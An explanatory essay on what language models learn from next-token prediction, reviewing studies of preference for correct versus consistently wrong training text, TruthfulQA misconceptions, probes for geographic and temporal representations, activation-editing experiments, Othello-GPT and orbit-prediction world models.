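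The loss is lowest when the correct solutions get 50%, so the other nine points of the 59% share must come from how networks learn or from the measure itself. The networks may give some probability to wrong solutions that the program could never have written. If a network gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed wrong ones and 15% to others, the correct solution's share of the listed total would be 59% without any preference for truth. Krestnikov acknowledges that his checks don't exclude a bias in networks trained on contradictory text. But when the text had four different slips for every correct solution, the correct share was 36%, while copying frequencies would give 20%. Unlisted solutions would need a much larger part of the probability to explain that gap.

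### Mistakes that follow a rule

The networks showed no preference for correct solutions over the main false rules at any size. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the networks followed it. With 60% of solutions false, the smallest network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false, in 90%. (There is only one possible wrong solution here, so the pairwise comparison doesn't exaggerate.)

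Krestnikov got a similar result with paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the training text, he replaced each name with another, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The networks gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

One false rule was an exception. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. With this rule, the largest network gave the correct solutions a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so we don't know exactly which kinds of rule a network learns as readily as the truth.

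In the first version of the paper, he argued that networks favor correct solutions because one correct rule is easier to compress than a collection of errors. His main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of pairs when there was one false rule, but 79% when each wrong solution followed one of two rules chosen at random. Under the new score, the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The earlier figure had risen only because the second false rule split the probability of error between two wrong solutions. In another experiment, he lengthened a single false rule by storing up to 64 constants in it, and this didn't raise the correct share either. He has withdrawn the claim that these experiments show an effect of compression, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated them.

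A further experiment suggests that the correct share depends on whether the network can predict the error. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which amount. In a network with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the program picked errors at random. When the amount depended on two digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 49.2%. The pattern held in networks with up to three billion parameters.

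The correct answer still had a higher probability than the wrong answer that the digit picked out, and much of the remaining probability went to other wrong answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks came to prefer the false answers. They may only have been less sure of the correct one. Krestnikov couldn't tell which explanation was right, partly because the two groups of networks had trained on different problems.

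### Sources that are right together

His networks had no way of telling who had written a solution, but most web text contains clues about its source. Earlier we saw that a network can use such clues to predict what a writer believes. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that this is how models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood in general. No writer is right about everything, but a model can group together writers who are right about different subjects if they share something, such as a formal style. Joshi and colleagues call the shared features a persona.

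Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much a model gains from recognising whether a document is true, using a simplified text where each document is either entirely true or filled with random falsehoods. Recognising this reduces the model's uncertainty about a later fact by up to one bit if half of the documents are true, but by only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. They also studied real news articles in which annotators had marked some events as certainly not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. However, these labels reflect what the article itself reports, so an article that correctly denies several rumours would contain many of them. The finding is therefore weak evidence that writers' mistakes cluster.

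Joshi and colleagues tested their idea by training a small network on equations. Each line named a speaker and used one of four invented operators, each with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction. The researchers picked one meaning of each operator at random as the true one. In one text, speakers A and B nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and speaker C nearly always used the false ones. A new speaker, G, appeared with only three of the operators and used the true meaning of each. The network then tended to predict the true meaning when G used the fourth.

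In another text, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, with little overlap. The network now tended to predict that G would use the false meaning, because the familiar speaker most like G was wrong about the fourth operator. The text included the true meaning of every operator, but nothing in it connected the speakers who were right.

The result shows that a network can learn which speakers belong together, which is different from learning what is true. The researchers chose the "true" meanings at random, so the network would presumably have learned just as well if they had swapped the labels. Training favors true claims only if accurate writers resemble each other more than inaccurate writers do. Accurate writers may often be more alike because they describe the same world, but conspiracy theorists also share a style and a set of claims.

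Joshi and colleagues also used probes to look for both answers just before the network gave one. Whether or not the speaker was truthful, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. Probes for an unrelated operator did much worse. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to suit the speaker. Networks trained on real text may not do this, because they have to infer who is writing, and the true answer may be harder to compute than the false one.

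### Learning more from some sources than others

A source's past reliability can also affect how much a model learns from it later. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) further trained a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters on text that referred to famous people by random aliases. Some documents stated whom an alias referred to, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of two sources. Other documents contained questions and answers, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Statements from the first source always agreed with these answers, and statements from the second never did.

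The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases from both sources, without any questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about these aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was clearer in larger models. A small network trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed the effect weakly, so it doesn't depend on pretraining.

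The second stage didn't reward this difference. The model only had to predict the words of the new statements, and it did so about equally well for both sources, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that after the first stage, an adjustment that helped predict a reliable source's statement was more likely to also improve answers to related questions. They found some evidence for this in the gradients but don't claim to have fully explained the effect.

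Favoring reliable sources could protect a model against a source that is regularly wrong, but "reliable" here only means that a source's statements help predict other documents. Websites that repeat the same conspiracy theory would also help predict each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about this, and they also found that a good record can mislead a model. When the first source was right for about 95% of its aliases and the second was wrong for about 95%, the model absorbed the first source's false statements more than the second source's true ones.

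The results for the reliable source are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias was, it did better on statements from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable source. This didn't happen when the model trained on all the documents together. The evidence that the model learned less from the unreliable source is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gave extra weight to the reliable one.

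### Seven years of bad luck

Many popular misconceptions are consistent errors, because people repeat the same false claim. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if that answer is likely in the model's training text. On questions that produce these falsehoods, a model that predicts text better should give false answers more often.

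The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

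The low scores partly reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tried more than half of them on GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which can favour models that say little. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. But the decline with size also appeared in models they hadn't used to select questions. When they turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each, larger models did better. This is fairly good evidence that the larger models had learned the misconceptions.

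Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which truthfulness, after declining with size, rose again in still larger models. More recent scores are much higher. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post introducing a version of the test with one true and one false option per question, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, while other models still had room to improve.

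We can learn little from these later scores about what prediction alone teaches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been through post-training, which can reward true answers, and even a little further training can change the result. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a model that already followed instructions, on correct answers to some TruthfulQA questions. It then answered 74% of the remaining questions truthfully, up from 39%, although the training answers didn't contain the facts it needed. About 160 training questions were enough. When trained on false answers instead, it was truthful only 10% of the time. On a separate set of misconceptions, however, training on true answers raised its score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. The model may partly have learned the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers, which are often "no".

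The multiple-choice versions have a similar weakness. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer in the original version up to 79.6% of the time without using the question. The new version was meant to fix this, but *Judging by the cover* reports that features such as an answer's length and number of negations still help identify the true answer. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have seen them in training. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, describe such leaks and shortcuts as common in multiple-choice tests.

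Researchers can study prediction by itself by testing a model before post-training. Wen, Wu and colleagues did this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), using OLMo 3, whose developers published versions saved throughout pretraining. They gave each version examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, labeled as such, then asked about claims where the truth is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Some versions judged these claims by whether they were true, and others by whether they sounded true. As training continued, the model switched between the two suddenly and repeatedly and didn't steadily improve, although its scores on ordinary tests were stable.

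In this test, "true" and "sounds true" fit the labeled examples equally well, so the examples give even a good predictor no clear basis for favoring one over the other. A model could therefore answer wrongly despite having stored the facts. The results do show that further pretraining doesn't reliably lead a model to favor truth when both would fit.

### Which mistakes cancel out

Prediction filters out mistakes best when different people make different ones, such as slips in arithmetic or misremembered dates. The right answer can then be the most likely prediction even if most documents are wrong. In Krestnikov's experiment, half of the training solutions were correct. The largest network answered 53% of test problems correctly when the other half contained random slips, but only 36% when they followed a false rule. This filtering also requires enough documents. If only two documents mention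 a person's birthplace and one of them is wrong, the right answer is no more common than the mistake.

A model learns a common mistake about as easily as an equally common truth. If the mistake comes from recognisable sources, like the travel forum in the Sydney example, the model can learn to predict it only in text from those sources.

A model may still avoid a shared mistake if it conflicts with other things people write. When Krestnikov added checks from other areas of mathematics to problems with a false rule, his smallest network preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. He hasn't repeated this with the score that covers all possible wrong solutions, so the improvement may be exaggerated. If it is real, mentions of the parliament and embassies in Canberra could help a model overcome the common mistake that Sydney is Australia's capital.

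## Whether models hold a map of the world or associations between place names

A model can use one claim to correct another only if its network has connected the two. Geography is good for studying such connections because the positions of places constrain each other. Anyone who knows how far Canberra is from Sydney, Melbourne and Adelaide can work out roughly where it is. A model might have something like a map, from which it could derive many such facts, or it might have only a large collection of associations, such as "Canberra" with "Australian" and "parliament".

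### Reading coordinates from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from versions of Llama 2 that had no post-training. They collected the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and cathedrals, and gave each name to the model on its own. For each name they recorded the activations at the last token, which are 8,192 numbers per layer in the largest version. They trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude from these numbers, and tested it on places that weren't in the probe's training data.

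The probe was linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights that give the smallest squared errors, with a penalty on large weights that makes it harder to memorise individual places. Gurnee and Tegmark measured its accuracy by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

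A perfect probe has an R² score of 1, and one that always guesses the average location scores 0. For the largest Llama 2, the probe scored 0.91 on places. A similar probe scored 0.84 on the death years of historical figures, drawn from a list of 37,539. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from always guessing the average, so it is 30% as large at a score of 0.91 and 71% as large at 0.5.

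The high scores were one of several reasons Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model". Larger models also did better. More flexible probes, which can fit curves, did hardly better than linear ones, so the network seems to lay out the information simply. Probes also mostly worked on kinds of place they hadn't been trained on, such as natural landmarks. Results were much worse for places within New York City, where the largest model scored 0.36, but many of those places are obscure.

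They also raised an objection to their own conclusion. The network might store only which country a place is in, with one signal for France, another for Japan and so on. The probe could then learn to output 46° north for the France signal and 36° north for the Japan signal. The resulting map would look fairly accurate, but it would be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates that the researchers supplied.

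To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% when no country was left out and 16% for places in a left-out country. The probe usually put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the network itself represents positions. The evidence for a timeline was better, since leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

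### Maps without a network

In 2009, long before large language models existed, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence. Louwerse and another colleague later found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so a text can contain a map even of places that don't exist.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to locate about 3,500 cities from either static embeddings (Word2Vec) or the activations of language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). The language models were not clearly better. Compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates, a linear probe had 50% less error with Word2Vec, 36% less with GPT-2 and 56% less with BERT-large. With a more flexible probe, Word2Vec did best. All the maps were poor, with average errors of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km.

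Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work and suggested that its models were too small, since the largest had 345 million parameters. But they didn't test static embeddings on their own lists of places and people, which were much longer. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did this for two of their six datasets, using the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. Each name was represented by the average of its words' embeddings, so "Caspian Sea" became the average of "Caspian" and "Sea". Three common sets of embeddings scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on coordinates, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama 2. On year of death, the embeddings scored between 0.42 and 0.57, and Llama 2 scored between 0.79 and 0.84.

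Averaging words is a crude way to represent a name. It can't tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and it turns a person into a mixture of everyone who shares either of their names. Barenholtz therefore also used embeddings that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. A program had computed each of these from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. They are still static, but each one stands for a single identified place or person. The table compares them on the places and people that have such an embedding:

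| Input to the probe | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Average of word embeddings (Wikipedia) | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Embedding of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
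| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article embeddings matched Pythia's R² on coordinates and came close to Llama 2's on dates. Much of what the language models add therefore seems to be working out which place or person a name refers to, which is difficult but doesn't require a map. The comparison favours the embeddings, though, because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer. Pythia's median error was also less than half that of the embeddings at almost the same R², probably because R² gives a lot of weight to a few very large errors.

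### The right country and the right century

Barenholtz then examined where the rest of Llama 2's advantage came from. He calculated how accurate it would be to guess, for every place, the average position of the places in its country. This method would get an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama 2. A high R² can therefore be reached without any information about where each place lies within its country.

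The probes predicted latitude poorly within countries, with a correlation between predicted and true values of 0.35 for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and 0.06 for GloVe. For dates, the correlation within centuries was at most 0.14 for any model or embedding he tested. He concludes that Llama 2's advantage comes mostly from choosing the right country or century. Richer word associations could explain that advantage, because places in one country share a language and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary.

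The argument is weaker for dates than for places. The historical figures span almost 2,800 years, and Llama 2's median error on the full test set was 95 years. A timeline with errors that large can't put people in order within a century, so the low correlation means that the timeline is imprecise, not that there isn't one. Choosing the right century out of almost thirty is most of what such a timeline could do.

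Even for places, Barenholtz's own results suggest that Llama 2 has some information about where they are within a country. He removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. It could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but it predicted locations within countries better than the first probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. The first probe had apparently missed some of this detail because getting the country right reduced its errors far more. These results fit Gurnee and Tegmark's for places in the United States, where a separate probe scored 0.86 for the largest model, although some of that score may come from identifying the state.

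Results are mixed when larger groups of places are left out. When Barenholtz trained probes without one of five continents, every probe did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average would have. Probes trained without the Americas typically missed American longitudes by more than 140 degrees. This is a hard test, since their training data included hardly any places that far west. Even a network with a good map could fail it if the network represents positions along a curve, because a linear probe can follow the curve only in regions it was trained on.

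The probes did better with dates. When their training data left out everyone who died between 1600 and 1814, guessing the average date of the remaining people would miss by more than 200 years for a typical person in the gap. The median error for people in the gap was 97 years with Llama 2 and 183 with GloVe. A probe that only recognised familiar centuries could not place these people, so Llama 2's activations seem to contain some chronological order. GloVe's smaller advantage over guessing suggests that word co-occurrence may contain a little of that order too.

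### Why word counts contain a map

Associations between place names can contain most of the information in a map, so the two are less distinct than these comparisons assume. A road atlas often has a table of the distances between cities. That table contains enough information to draw a map, apart from which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image. Counts of how often place names appear together can work like a noisy version of that table. Liétard and colleagues give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but often appear in the same sentence because a bridge connects them.

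Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out when this happens. Word2Vec and similar methods choose each word's list of numbers so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how much more often than chance the two words occur together. Suppose this score depends only on the distance d between two places, and call it C(d). The squared distance between the lists for two places is then

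C(0) + C(0) − 2 × C(d)

Nearby places occur together more often, so as d grows, C falls and the lists move further apart. If C(0) is 1 and C(d) halves every 500 km, the squared distance between two places' lists is 1 when the places are 500 km apart, 1.5 at 1,000 km and 1.75 at 1,500 km. The embeddings preserve which places are closer together but compress long distances. Karkada and colleagues found that a similar curve describes real text well for months of the year and for historical years.

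They also removed every sentence that mentioned two different months. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. They explain that the time of year affects many other words, so "January" and "February" get similar embeddings from the words around them, even if the two never appear in the same sentence. Similarly, in the umbrella example, a cause that nobody mentioned affected all the reports.

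The best reply to Barenholtz is that if a probe can recover a city's rough location from static embeddings, they contain information about the world, even though a simple method extracted it from word counts. The information is there because where things are affects people's lives and therefore their writing. Barenholtz doesn't deny this, and he explicitly leaves open whether language models have internal models of the world. But his result weakens one reason for thinking they do, since a probe can recover much of the same geographic information from co-occurrence alone.

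Such a map would still have the faults of the text it was learned from. London and New York probably appear together much more often than their distance would suggest, just as plane crashes are mentioned more often than their frequency would suggest. When Barenholtz looked for words whose embeddings resembled those of places further east, he found British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". A probe that relies on spelling can locate many places correctly, but it would misplace an American town whose newspaper preferred British spelling.

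### City 50337

The clearest difference between a map and a list of associations is what one can do with them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could identify an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. They further trained GPT-3.5, an already post-trained OpenAI model, on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, replacing each city's name with a label like "City 50337". A typical statement gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 km, and others gave compass directions.

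One distance puts a city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it down to two points, and a third determines which is correct. To make this harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't pick a nearby city. They also added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so that it couldn't look for exact matches with memorised figures. Each example was a separate document, and none identified City 50337.

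When asked afterwards for the city's real name, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the five cities involved would be right 20% of the time. The models were also asked to pick a common food of the city from five options, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries, and they gave the right answer a probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better on both kinds of question.

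The models probably identified the city during training, although no single example required them to name it. They did not simply recall the distances and work out the name when asked. An ordinary GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt did no better than the researchers' baseline when asked for an immediate answer.

Co-occurrence can't easily explain this. In the new text, "City 50337" appeared alongside Santiago and Kinshasa but never alongside France or French food. To answer the question about food, the model had to connect the distances with what it had already learned about Paris. Training apparently made the network process "City 50337" much as it processed "Paris", because this was an efficient way to predict the distances.

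That still doesn't prove the models have a map. Web text gives the distances between many large cities, and the network may have matched the approximate distances of City 50337 with those it had stored for Paris. The models strongly favored famous cities. When the unknown city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also predicted distances to cities within 2,000 km much less accurately, although a map with the unknown city in the right place would give those distances too. Treutlein and colleagues think the models may just have had trouble giving distances shorter than any in their training.

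The instructions also helped, because the prompt in every example explained that a company had encoded real cities with ID numbers. The models therefore didn't have to infer that "City 50337" was a city. The experiment is good evidence that prediction can lead a model to infer a fact nobody stated and connect it to other knowledge. But it started with a model that had already learned a lot about Paris, so we learn less from it about how pretraining teaches geography.

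### Moving Tokyo to Argentina

City 50337 also avoids a problem with probes, which may find information that the network doesn't use. When GPT-2 completes "Tokyo is in the country of", it might recall "Japan" directly from the name. A probe could still read off Tokyo's latitude by combining signals that the network uses for other purposes. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this limit, which also applies to the truth probes that researchers have used to look for beliefs.

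Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the difference matters because some kind of match between a network's states and the world is easy to find, and may be only a by-product of both matching the structure of text. In a rat's brain, certain cells respond to particular locations, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. Scientists call this pattern a map partly because, according to several models of route planning, the rat uses it to find the shortest way to food. If the pattern matched the surroundings less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

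Researchers can check for such use by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's answers change to match. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in Llama 2 whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its value while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", which changed the decade the model predicted. When they set some other units to zero, the model became worse at predicting words such as "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna. These results are better evidence of use than the probes, but they involve only a few units and examples, and a unit that responds to Europe needn't be part of a map.

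In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to predict a city's position from the activations of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They then used the probe to edit the activations so that the predicted position changed. Moving it away from the city's true position cut the model's accuracy at naming the city's country by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

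The large drop is hard to interpret. Repeatedly pushing activations away from the truth may take them far outside the network's normal range, which could damage much more than the location. Random changes had no effect in a related test, but they don't target anything. A more specific edit moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The researchers had trained a classifier on the network's last layer to name a city's country. After the edit, its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell. The change was too small to alter the final answer, so the location seems to have had some influence without deciding the country.

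Editing a model's internal representations has had clearer effects in simpler settings. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the positions of objects in a model's representation of a small scene changed whether the model placed them to the left or right. Researchers have made similar edits in models trained on board games. But *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) finds that language models' spatial representations are fragile and only weakly connected to the models' decisions, even though editing those representations can change the output.

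Asking which country a city is in is also a poor test, because a network can store the country separately from the position. A better test would ask about things that depend on position in different ways. If Tokyo moved to where Buenos Aires is, it would be much closer to Santiago, it would have winter in July, and its clocks would be twelve hours behind. Its people would still speak Japanese. If a network works out distances and seasons from a map, editing Tokyo's position should change those answers together without changing the answer about language. If the edit also made the model answer that people in Tokyo speak Spanish, it would have changed the associations of Tokyo's name rather than its position on a map.

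## Whether accurate prediction yields the process behind the data

An edit to Tokyo's position in a text model is hard to judge, partly because nobody can say exactly which of the model's other predictions should change. In a board game, the rules determine which predictions should change. Researchers have therefore trained networks on games and simulated planets to test whether a network that predicts a sequence accurately also learns the process that produced it.

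### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network similar to GPT-2, called Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a sentence with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. (The other four squares have discs from the start.) The training text contained no boards or rules and didn't indicate which squares were next to each other.

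The board is a hidden cause, like the rain in the umbrella example. Suppose 40 squares are empty and ten of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the empty squares has a loss of log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, on the next move. One that spreads it evenly over the legal moves has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. To reach the lower loss, a network needs information about the colours of the discs, which can change many times during a game.

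In new games, Othello-GPT's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It hadn't just memorised games. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any games that began with it, the network's first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. A slightly more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The probe was equally flexible in both cases, so the improvement must come from what the network had learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work well if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or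 "the opponent's" instead of black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so this description is more useful to it. A probe can therefore fail because researchers trained it to find the wrong description.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues edited the network's activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that can't occur in any legal game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network was applying the rules to positions unlike any in its training data, which is far clearer evidence that it uses its internal representation than the edits to Tokyo's position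 provided.

The squares that affected a network's predictions also depended on its training text. For the network trained on random games, they were mostly the squares that made a move legal. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, also responded to many other squares, as expected if it was learning which moves experts prefer. But its top prediction was an illegal move about 5% of the time, probably because it had far fewer games to learn from.

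### Why the network tracks squares it doesn't need yet

At any point in a game, the colours of many squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet the probes found those colours too. A perfect predictor could ignore them until they mattered, because it could work them out later from the full list of moves, which stays in its context.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains this by tracing how errors change a network during training. For example, Othello-GPT uses the activations it computes after move 20 to predict move 21. Training uses the error in that prediction to adjust the parameters, making these activations more useful for predicting move 21. Rofin and colleagues call this direct learning.

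The network can also use the same activations when it predicts move 30, because attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones. An error at move 30 therefore passes back through attention and can train the network to compute something at move 20 that it needs only ten moves later. This is called pre-caching.

Finally, the network uses the same parameters at every position. If errors at move 35 train it to track a corner, it will run the same computation at move 20, whether or not the corner matters there. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and prove that the three parts add up to the whole gradient.

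This account predicts that a network will represent irrelevant squares less well, because direct learning gives it no reason to track them, but that it will still represent them to some extent. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained a network on random Othello games and found the directions in its activations that represented each square. They then repeated the training with the same starting parameters and the same order of games. At each step, they estimated how much each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, which have no natural unit:

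| Source of the change | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The results fit the prediction. For irrelevant squares, the effect of direct learning is indistinguishable from zero, and the network seems to learn them mainly through circuit sharing and partly through pre-caching. Probes were also more accurate on relevant squares than on irrelevant ones in every layer, especially the deeper layers.

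Rofin and colleagues used a simpler task to test networks with and without these indirect routes. Each sequence began with random tokens and then repeated whichever token had been most common. Counting tokens during the random part doesn't help predict the next one, but the count is needed later. The researchers blocked pre-caching by stopping errors from passing back to earlier positions, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate parameters for the two parts. The networks represented the most common token least reliably during the random part when both routes were blocked, and restoring either one improved this.

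Training on next-word prediction can also reward processing that helps only with later words. In the detective novel argument, a clue on page 10 may not help a model predict the next word on that page. But if the clue and the last page both fit in the model's context, training on a wrong guess at the culprit's name can change how the model processes clues when it first reads them.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

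Astronomers could predict the movements of planets before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also explains things that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as tides and falling apples.

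Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They simulated ten million solar systems and turned the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

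Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict forces. The force on a planet is a simple function of the masses and positions that determine its orbit, so a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples. They gave it the correct forces for 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of systems, and it produced a different formula for each. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

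Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That conclusion probably reads too much into the formulas. All five came from one network's predictions, and a program fitting erratic numbers is likely to return a different odd formula each time. The results do show that the predictions followed no simple law.

Another possible problem is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could hardly have learned from positions because mass has almost no effect on a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. This can't explain all the failures. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues removed the effect of each planet's mass by scaling the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The resulting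 formula was still wrong, although its force at least decreased with distance.

### Treating equal boards alike and telling different ones apart

Testing forces shows whether a network can learn one particular consequence of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe, which checks how a network generalises from a few examples. (An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.)

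In Othello, players can often reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences of moves, then had it label other sequences. They repeated this 100 times with new random labels. If the network generalises by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, whichever label that is. The probe measures this in two ways:

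- respecting state = P(same answer | same board)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

A network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first measure without distinguishing between different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. For orbits, where positions and speeds vary continuously, they use a related measure that compares the network's generalisations with those of a learner given the true state.

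After a network was pretrained on millions of Othello games, 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves, but it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same kind of network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining therefore didn't improve the first score and lowered the second.

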